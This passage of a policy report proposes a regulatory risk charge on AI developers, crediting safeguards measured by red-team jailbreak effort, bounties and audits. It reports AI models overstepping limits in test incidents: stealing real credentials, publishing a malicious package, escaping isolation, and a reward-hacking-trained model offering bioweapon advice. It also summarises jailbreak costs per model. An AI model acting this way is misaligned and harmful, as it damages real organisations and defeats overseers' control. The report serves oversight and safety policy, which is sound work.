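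Account bans need a separate test, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have little time to attack anything else. Clymer and colleagues would tell testers when they would have been banned, and add a penalty to their recorded time. To set the penalty, another team would try to get around the developer's identity checks, and experts would adjust the result for illegal methods the team can't use.

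The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the length of the test. Their shape is important, and it depends on whether the attacker has a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly any harmful request. An attacker who has one needs to put in the effort only once. Otherwise, each request may take a new trick and more effort.

### The equations

The calculation has these inputs:

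- *a*, the number of attempts per year
- *D*, the average damage if an attempt succeeds
- *f*(*t*), the distribution of the time *t* that attackers are willing to invest
- *p*ₙₒₙₑ(*t*), the chance of success after time *t* with no AI system
- *p*ₚᵣₑ(*t*), the same chance with an AI system that has no safeguards
- *Q*, the number of harmful requests an attacker makes per unit of time when nothing blocks them
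- *E*(*r*), the total time needed to get around the safeguards for *r* requests

The red team measures *E*(*r*). Experts estimate the rest, with help from tests of what the AI system can do. In each scenario, the yearly risk is the number of attempts, times the damage, times the chance of success averaged over patient and impatient attackers:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The uplift, or the risk that the protected AI system adds, is the difference between two such sums:

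uplift = *R*(with safeguards) − *R*(no AI)

The paper's printed equation for the risk without AI contains *p*ₚᵣₑ, apparently by mistake, since its definitions call for *p*ₙₒₙₑ. One more equation brings in the red team's result:

*p*ₚₒₛₜ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ₚᵣₑ(*r*/*Q*)

Here *p*ₚₒₛₜ is the chance of success with safeguards in place. An attacker needs time *r*/*Q* to make *r* requests of an unprotected model. With safeguards, the same progress takes *E*(*r*) longer.

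Clymer and colleagues do not discuss a risk charge, but their quantities lead directly to a credit:

*c* = 1 − (uplift with safeguards ÷ uplift without safeguards)

Both uplifts contain *a* × *D*, so it cancels out of the percentage reduction. A regulator could therefore badly misjudge the number of attempts and the damage and still get the percentage right, although the charge would be wrong. This holds only if safeguards don't change the number of attempts, as the method assumes.

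### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Attackers make ten attempts a year, and each success causes $10 billion in damage. Most attackers give up after a month, but a few persist for a year. Their chance of success grows by 0.02 percentage points a month without AI and by 0.2 points a month with it. The safeguards delay any help from the AI system by two months.

| Time invested | Share of attackers | Success without AI | Success with AI, no safeguards | Success with AI, two-month delay |
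| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 70% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 3 months | 25% | 0.06% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 5% | 0.24% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Average | | 0.041% | 0.41% | 0.164% |
| Expected yearly harm | | $41 million | $410 million | $164 million |

Someone who persists for three months gets one month of help, which is worth 0.2%, while someone who quits after one month gets none. Taken literally, the equation would give the person who quits no chance of success. But an attacker can always ignore the AI system, so the example gives each attacker the better of the two chances, with or without it.

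Without safeguards the AI system adds $369 million of expected harm a year, and with them it adds $123 million. The credit is two thirds. Other delays give these results:

| Delay | Harm added by AI | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $369 million | 0% |
| 1 month | $183 million | 50% |
| 2 months | $123 million | 67% |
| 4 months | $68 million | 82% |

The first month of delay is worth $186 million, mainly because 70% of attackers give up before they get any help. The second month is worth only $60 million. With a two-month delay, $123 million remains, of which $88 million comes from the 5% of attackers who persist for a year.

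The share of attackers who would persist for a year is a guess, and the credit depends heavily on it. If 10% persisted for a year and 65% quit after a month, the same two-month delay would earn a credit of 55% instead of 67%. Safeguards that doubled the time needed for every AI-assisted step would earn 56%, but they would cut the year-long attackers' chance of success to 1.2%, compared with 2.0% under the two-month delay. A regulator worried mostly about persistent attackers should therefore check whether a safeguard keeps adding time as an attack proceeds.

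### What the estimate depends on

The test requests have to represent what real attackers would ask. This is hard when there are many routes to the same harm, because a filter may block the tested route and miss another. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are unusually easy to get help with. They reason that an attacker who fails at these will probably fail at the others.

The red team also has to be at least as able and motivated as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors with a record of defeating safeguards, and pay them a flat wage plus a bonus that rises with the risk they demonstrate. The developer would drop contractors who did much worse than their peers, and none could own shares in the company. The team would have everything a novice might have, including other AI models and money to buy jailbreaks on black markets. The developer would not train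 the safeguards on the team's attacks, except through the routine patching that also happens after release, so that the safeguards don't become specialized against this one team.

These rules are sensible, but under a risk charge the developer would have a strong reason to bend them. In the example, a red team that takes two months instead of one saves the developer $60 million a year. The developer could get that result by hiring slower people, so the regulator should choose the red team and set its bonuses, even if the developer pays the bill.

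Experts still have to guess how long attackers persist and how much AI helps them. Forecasts of such quantities have often been far off, as the surveys on biology and computer worms show. Clymer and colleagues say they use a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also assume that AI changes the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, and that attackers would send a protected model the same requests in the same order as an unprotected one. They accept that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing sufficiently cautious numbers.

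That caution suits a decision about whether to release a model, but it can distort a charge. If the developer assumes at every step that attackers are quick and patient, it will calculate an upper limit on the risk, and the charge will credit safeguards with less than their expected value. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations can burden companies unnecessarily. A regulator could run the calculation twice, using best estimates to set the charge and cautious ones to decide whether to permit release.

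### One month to respond

A red team's result can go out of date soon after a model's release, when many more people start looking for jailbreaks and sharing them. An attacker who copies one from a forum skips the work that the red team measured. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testing to continue for as long as the model is in use, with the red team also watching social media and black markets. Continued testing also means the developer doesn't need to extrapolate far from old curves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which summarizes their paper, describes the aim as a continuous signal of risk.

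If the tests predict that the risk will pass the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call this period arbitrary, but they checked it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. The risk rose gradually because attackers needed time to use the AI system's help. With the simulation's example settings, it took three months to reach the threshold. They acknowledge that a month is too long if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats as an open problem. Some cyberattacks are probably among them.

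Developers sometimes respond much faster. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that OpenAI took one business day to fix two flaws that US government testers found in its ChatGPT Agent. The UK institute's testers found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's biology safeguards, and their findings also led to fixes.

Under a risk charge, a universal jailbreak that anyone can use cuts the delay to zero, so the developer gets no credit. In the example, the developer would owe $369 million a year instead of $123 million, or $20.5 million more for each month that the jailbreak worked. If the risk rose at once and fell as soon as the developer fixed the problem, a jailbreak that worked for one month would lower the year's credit from 67% to 61%, and one that worked for three months would lower it to 50%.

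The gradual rise in the simulation suggests that these figures overstate the loss. However, attackers can keep the answers they collect before a jailbreak is fixed, and the simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not attract new attackers. It seems reasonable to suspend the credit from the day testers confirm the jailbreak until the new safeguards pass a test. Each month of delay would then cost the developer $20.5 million, which would give it a reason to repair the safeguards quickly.

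The US government has already restricted a developer's permission to sell a model in similar circumstances. Anthropic reported that governments, private organizations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 before its launch in June 2026, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. On June 12 the government placed export controls on the model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) attributes the government's action to an alleged jailbreak that worked only on certain cybersecurity tasks.

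Anthropic trained a new filter to block those requests, and TechSpot reported that a US government testing unit evaluated both the old and the new safeguards. Access returned on July 1, after what Bove (2026) called a fragile truce between the company and the administration in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The suspension lasted 19 days, well within the one-month rule.

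Anthropic had lost all access to the model because of a narrow jailbreak, even for uses unrelated to cybersecurity. A credit could instead fall in proportion, with the regulator suspending the part earned by cybersecurity safeguards and leaving the part for biology in place. The Decoder reported that the repair's new filter rejects harmless programming tasks more often, a drawback that no credit would reflect. A developer could earn a large credit with a filter that refuses almost everything, although it would lose customers.

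### How much effort safeguards have cost attackers

Security engineers call the effort needed to break a system its work factor. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) applies this idea to language models, and notes that a weakness matters only in relation to what realistic attackers can spend. There is no standard way yet to report the work factor of AI safeguards. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report how easily testers can bypass a safeguard and how capable the model is afterward, separately for each way they offer the model to customers. The measurements published so far are difficult to compare because they use hours, dollars or success rates.

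The clearest sign of progress comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The Institute's testers attacked the biology safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a publicly known universal jailbreak and apply it to the earlier model. The later model required a new jailbreak and more than seven hours, a roughly 40-fold increase in effort. Once jailbroken, the two models were about equally willing to answer.

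Seven hours is short compared with an attempt that lasts months, so even a 40-fold increase would earn only a small credit. In the worked example, with a working month of 160 hours, a seven-hour delay would earn a credit of 2.4% and a 10-minute delay would earn 0.06%. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than an expert. If novices took 23 times as long, the delay would be a month and the credit 50%. Most of the credit would then depend on the ratio of novices' time to experts' time, which the test did not measure. A regulator could commission a cheap study to measure it by giving the same task to novices.

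The institute also found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Protection was uneven, and usually much weaker outside biology. Across models, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them. This is encouraging for a risk charge because it means developers can respond to a financial incentive by strengthening their safeguards.

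The work factor can also fall quickly. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) had already cited some evidence that getting around safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. It also reported that attackers using one common kind of attack succeeded about half the time within ten tries. When software can search for jailbreaks, hours of expert work are a poor measure of the barrier, and the cost in dollars may be a better one.

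In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the nonprofit FAR.AI estimated that cost for four flagship models in July 2026. They assembled candidate jailbreaks from mostly public techniques, either at random or with expert guidance. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, such as biology or cyberattacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the minimum cost for the two models for which they found no universal jailbreak.

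| | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-guided candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The large difference between the models is convincing because all four faced the same attacks. The $14,000 figure is weaker evidence because it is a statistical lower limit that depends partly on how many candidates the testers tried. If they had tried twice as many and still found nothing, the limit would have roughly doubled. The test also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can be more powerful. Within weeks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that someone had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

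Timm and colleagues also compared Grok 4.5 with its predecessor, Grok 4.3. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they produced about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. A credit should therefore expire when a new version comes out, even if the developer says it has improved the safeguards.

A large total of testing hours can also make a safeguard look stronger than it is. Anthropic reported in 2025 that 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours trying to defeat a prototype filter. They averaged about 16 hours each, so even if all of them had failed, we would learn little about how the filter would fare against an attacker who persists for months. A later public challenge drew 339 participants. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*,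 four teams passed all the levels and shared $55,000, and one of them did it with a universal jailbreak.

### Whether a bounty's price could measure strength

Some developers pay bounties to people who report jailbreaks. If anyone could claim $50,000 for a universal jailbreak and nobody did, finding one would presumably take skilled people more than $50,000 worth of time. At $200 an hour, that is 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work. A six-week delay would earn a credit of nearly 60% in the worked example. Also, $50,000 is more than a novice could spend, as Clymer and colleagues define the term. Their hypothetical developer also pays for reported jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay.

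The advertised rewards have risen. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in August 2024 and up to $25,000 in May 2025. By 2026 its top reward was $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. In July 2026 OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). These increases don't show that the safeguards have become stronger, because each developer chooses what to offer. It may pay more because a jailbreak would now do more damage, or because too few people applied. OpenAI also pays up to $172,000 for exceptional discoveries of ordinary security flaws (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), but it would be unreasonable to conclude from this that its other systems are over three times as hard to break as its biology safeguards.

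The useful evidence is whether anyone claims the reward, but someone with a working jailbreak might not claim it at present, for several reasons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic make researchers apply to join their reward programs for jailbreaks involving biological and similar weapons, and sign agreements that bar them from publishing what they find. The two companies grade the reports themselves, by standards they don't disclose. Other companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), exclude jailbreaks from their programs. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

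Competition lowers the value of a reward too. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) promised $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions. A researcher who expected a one-in-four chance of being first should spend no more than $6,250 on the search. A bounty also pays only once, whereas a criminal who sold the same jailbreak to twenty buyers at $5,000 each would make $100,000, twice OpenAI's current reward of $50,000. Each buyer would then pay only $5,000 to get past the safeguards, so the price of a copy is a better guide to the risk than the cost of the original discovery.

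Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse, paid for partly by the developers, that would take reports all year, grade them by a common standard and alert every affected company. It would also publish how often people found jailbreaks and how long developers took to fix them. A risk charge would make independent grading essential. In the worked example, a developer that accepted a valid claim would pay $50,000 for the report and lose $20.5 million of credit each month until it fixed the problem, so it would have a strong incentive to reject the claim.

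A regulator could then have the clearinghouse raise the reward in steps until someone claimed it. A successful claim would prove that a jailbreak was available at that price, and the credit should fall immediately. An unclaimed reward would be weaker evidence, since the people best able to claim it might have found a buyer who paid more.

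## What AI companies claim for their safeguards and what outsiders can check

Expert forecasts and red-team tests depend on information that developers hold, and as of December 2026 developers have published a good deal of it. At least 12 companies have a safety framework, which is a policy for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks. Developers also publish system cards, which report tests of a particular model, and some publish risk reports on the danger from their models as a whole. Companies write these documents themselves and decide what to leave out, so a regulator has to work out which claims someone has tested and which an outsider could check.

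### Grades for safety frameworks

Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI graded 12 AI companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They used 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and weighted by importance. A company scored 0% on a criterion its framework didn't mention and 100% if its commitments were exemplary. Phrases such as "may consider" earned less than firm promises.

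| Area | What a framework should contain | Median score | Best company | Best provisions combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk identification | Known risks, a search for new ones, and models of how harm could occur | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk the company will accept, and measurable limits based on that | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards chosen in advance, checks that they work, and monitoring | 21% | 41% | 54% |
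| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks, and what the public learns | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 34% | 54% |

The last column shows the score a company would get if it copied the best provision anyone had adopted for each criterion. Anthropic scored 34% overall, OpenAI 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The other seven companies scored between 8% and 18%.

The most useful commitment for crediting safeguards would pair two thresholds: if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of danger, its safeguards must reach a certain measured strength. The company would use a risk model to show why that strength is enough. Such pairs fall under risk analysis and evaluation, where even the imaginary company would score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and none published probabilities for its risk scenarios. A regulator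 could learn from these frameworks which safeguards a company intends to use, but not how much of the risk they remove.

The overall grade would be a poor substitute. If a company's credit on a $100 million charge equaled its grade, a median company could save another $36 million a year by copying the best passages from its rivals' frameworks. Stelling and colleagues graded whether commitments were present, not whether they were well designed or kept. They point out that a company could earn marks for thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an audit by someone without the expertise to do one. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card.

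Graders also disagree. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind the same 20% but gave Meta only 5%. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third. SaferAI disclosed this and the score may well be fair, but a regulator would want graders who haven't advised the companies they grade. Grades go out of date too. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that had earned it 34%.

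### Measured effects, judgments and assertions

AI companies support some claims about their safeguards much better than others. The best evidence in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) comes from an experiment. AI models learn partly by practicing tasks for rewards, and a faulty task can teach them to cheat, so Anthropic screens its training tasks for such faults. To see what a model would be like without this screening, it deliberately trained one on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it was willing to give advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several models that Anthropic has released, misbehaved less.

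This is a *measured effect* and good evidence that faulty tasks do harm. But it doesn't show how much risk the screening removes, because nobody knows how many faulty tasks a model would encounter without screening, or how many still get through. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings.

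Anthropic suspects that this work may have prevented more serious incidents. This is *expert judgment* from people who know the system well but have a reason to rate their own efforts highly.

Published judgments can also be firmer than the analysis behind them. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The two versions are consistent, but a regulator with only the public one would not have known how close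 to two the company's estimate was.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) contains an example of *bare assertion*. It describes how the company's models broke into real organizations' systems during tests, while running without the filters that protect released models. Anthropic wrote that those filters would have blocked the behavior. This is probably true, but the company gave no test result to support it. It could presumably get one with little effort by running the recorded attacks through the filters, and a regulator could reasonably withhold credit until it did.

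Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened their protections when tests could not rule out that a new model might help someone make biological weapons. But they found important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in practice, partly because models change too quickly for anyone to test them under realistic conditions and collect systematic data.

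### Isolation that nobody had tested

The filters were off during those tests, so the relevant safeguard was isolation from the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which isolation failed during a test of hacking ability. In the three that Anthropic had described in July, the model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Irregular, an outside partner, had built the test environments, and a misconfiguration had left them online.

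Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. A research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

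Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open. A description of the tests and the instructions to the model would have been the same either way, so a regulator relying on them could have given credit for isolation that did not exist. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment itself.

The failure also went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident in July. Its first review covered about 141,000 test runs and found three of the four incidents. The fourth happened in January, and Anthropic discovered it in August, after coming across a missed set of transcripts while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found the same four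 incidents and no others as serious. This result is reassuring but limited, because a search that catches only 80% of such cases would still find all four known ones about 41% of the time.

The first review found attacks on real systems in six runs, or about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure how often the isolation failed, because it leaves out any runs in which the connection was open but the model never used it. Also, a thousand runs in one misconfigured environment test the configuration only once.

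Two other incidents from the same summer show that checking the configuration isn't enough. OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An inspector who tried to open an outside website from inside each environment would probably have exposed Anthropic's problem in minutes. OpenAI's environment would have passed the same check, and only someone who attacked it could have found the flaw.

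By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, which was then its standard practice in cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organizations. That 21% rate comes from a single exercise with the filters off, so it can't be generalized to the model's behavior elsewhere. But it suggests that the model's training was a weak safeguard in such tests without isolation.

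Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape it under close supervision. It also asks them to tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access, and to monitor every run as it happens. These checks would produce dated results, which a regulator could credit for the environment tested and for a limited time.

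### Who can look inside the companies

Several outside groups can now see more than companies publish, and METR's staff have the most access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access like an employee's. The company also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. METR had already run a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

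| | Access | Right to publish | Company's powers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's pilot with four companies | Best internal models, their raw reasoning, and non-public information | Companies had no right to approve the public report | Could redact non-public information, or withdraw silently |
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Can require redactions |
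| OpenAI's four assessors | Each within an agreed scope | Assessors publish independently | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

The details of METR's access come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) also reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot block METR's conclusions.

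METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is an improvement on a company's own report because readers know that something is missing, but they still can't check the reasoning. A regulator basing a credit on such an assessment would need the unredacted version.

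METR disclosed several limits of its pilot. Companies could withdraw at any point before they had approved the use of their information. METR contested redactions only when it had a strong case, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These are sensible compromises for an evaluator that companies can turn away, but a risk charge requires comparisons because it has to charge some developers more than others. METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies have provided access and free use of their models. In a 2025 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR had to take many of the company's statements on trust. It warned that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried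 to game them, which a charge would give developers a reason to do.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading companies signed in September 2026, will bring in more outsiders. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That wording leaves open what they may see or publish and what a company may redact. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire auditors by December 31, a month before the January 31, 2027 deadline for minimum standards for internal controls.

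Auditors need a claim to check and an agreed way of checking it, as well as better access. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature, because companies do not make standardized claims about risk that auditors could cleanly verify or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) likewise found no stable scientific consensus, and found that many AI safety practices don't fit established risk management.

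METR judged that AI agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission in early 2026, but could not have made them hard to shut down. This finding is useful, but it is not a probability, and no one could work out from it how much a particular safeguard had reduced the risk. A regulator could help by requiring companies to make testable claims, such as how long a filter delays a novice in the uplift model.

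### Verification under California's SB 53

California has made companies' claims partly enforceable. Its 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers how they use models internally. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is small compared with a credit. A 40-point credit on a $100 million charge would save a developer $40 million a year, as much as 40 maximum fines. The fine may also encourage vague frameworks, because developers can reduce their risk of a violation by committing to less.

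*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, examines how California should carry out SB 53. The law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. Singer and colleagues support this approach as a way to generate evidence for later policy. But they conclude that California still has to strengthen the pool of people and organizations able to do the verifying, and make sure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. The similar laws that SB 53 has inspired in New York and Illinois will presumably need the same scarce evaluators.

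Incident reports would help a regulator correct the credits it gives for safeguards, but a company can report only what it has noticed. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January case. Its first disclosure covered three organizations, and the two it could reach had not detected the intrusions. A reporting rule should therefore also require companies to look for incidents.

### Whether safety cases become paperwork

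Developers could combine their scattered evidence in a safety case, the kind of structured argument for which Clymer and colleagues designed their calculation. Other industries have used safety cases for decades. The best-known failure involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot air duct. The design flaw was decades old, and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case that should have found it.

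*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, yet the Ministry of Defence's project team and its independent adviser accepted that the work was complete. A developer with a profitable model and no catastrophe so far could easily make the same assumption. A risk-based charge would add a financial reason to conclude that the model is safe.

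In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn that AI safety cases could go the same way. They think AI researchers tend to build the argument after the model is finished, and call the model safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers argue that a plane is safe by pointing to decisions throughout the design that made a crash less likely, and treat the tests as only one part of the argument. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely confirms a decision already made.

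The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt goes further, concluding that safety cases harm people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk, from the start of development until the system's retirement. The writer must also explain why each piece of evidence supports the claim above it, which makes gaps visible. They criticize one published example for claiming that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, then presenting evidence without an argument connecting it to the claim.

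The test environments that were left online support this reply. A structured argument that the tests could not harm outsiders would have had to claim that no route led to the internet and support that claim with the result of a connection test. Anthropic acknowledged that careful validation of the access paths would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. An honest writer would have noticed that there was no test result to cite, but a careless one would have cited the partner's specification, and a careless reader would have accepted it, as the Nimrod's customer accepted the open hazards. The structure makes a gap easier to find, but the writer or reader still has to be willing to look for it.

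For that reason a regulator might pay a second team to write the argument that the system is dangerous. Some AI researchers have proposed such "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues object that industry authorities, including the Ministry of Defence, considered and rejected risk cases, and that the original idea was to replace safety cases, not add to them. This objection seems weak under a risk charge, because the developer saves money if its own argument succeeds and the second team would not. Both arguments would need regular revision. Methods for overseeing AI systems can weaken as the models improve, so any credit for them should expire.

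## Fuel depots: rules for counting layers of protection

A safety case usually relies on several safeguards, and so would most claims for credit. The regulator would have to decide how much credit to give the combination. Engineers at fuel depots and chemical plants have a method for assessing combined safeguards, with explicit rules about which ones count. UK fuel depots adopted it after an explosion at a site that had two separate protections against overfilling.

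### How the Buncefield tank overflowed

On the evening of December 10, 2005, gasoline began flowing from a pipeline into Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot, north of London. A gauge displayed the fuel level in the control room and was meant to trigger alarms if the level rose too high. If the level kept rising, a separate switch was meant to close the valves automatically. At 3:05 the next morning the gauge stuck. The alarms relied on its reading, so they didn't sound, and the switch didn't work either. Gasoline began spilling from the roof at 5:37 and formed a cloud of vapor about 360 meters across. The cloud exploded just after 6:00, injuring more than 40 people and starting a fire that lasted five days.

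The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated jointly with the Environment Agency. Their account, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, describes how both protections had failed long before that night. The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months. The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the contractor that installed it, Motherwell Control Systems, apparently thought the padlock only prevented tampering and left it off. Without the padlock, a routine test could leave the switch disabled.

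Motherwell also maintained the gauge. The two devices were separate, but they depended on the same contractor and on the same managers, who kept no proper record of faults in either. Supervisors had also got used to filling tanks until an alarm sounded, which made the alarms part of normal operation instead of a backup. Courts later convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

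### Multiplying the layers

Regulators and the industry chose a method called layers of protection analysis to work out how reliable overfill protection needed to be. Chemical companies had developed it in the 1990s, and Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, date its general use to a 2001 textbook. The analyst estimates how often a triggering event happens, such as an operator sending fuel to the wrong tank. The analyst then multiplies this by each layer's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't work when needed:

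yearly frequency of harm = frequency of trigger × chance of other necessary conditions × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

The analyst repeats this for every trigger, adds up the results and compares the total with a target. If the total exceeds the target, the site needs another layer or a better one, and the size of the gap determines how reliable that layer must be.

*Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) gives the example of a tank that ships fill 50 times a year. A large explosion needs calm weather (3% probability) and ignition (80%). The tank has three layers of protection, each of which fails one time in ten: a gauge alarm with an operator to respond, a level check by a second operator, and an automatic shutoff.

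| Trigger | Times per year | Layers that earn credit | Explosions per million years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gauge sticks or reads low during filling | 0.014 | Two, without the alarm | 3.3 |
| Operator sends fuel to the wrong tank | 0.25 | All three | 6.0 |
| Operator miscalculates the free space | 0.25 | All three | 6.0 |
| Ship delivers too much | 0.25 | All three | 6.0 |
| Inlet valve fails to close | 0.003 | Two, without the alarm | 0.7 |
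| Total | | | 22 |

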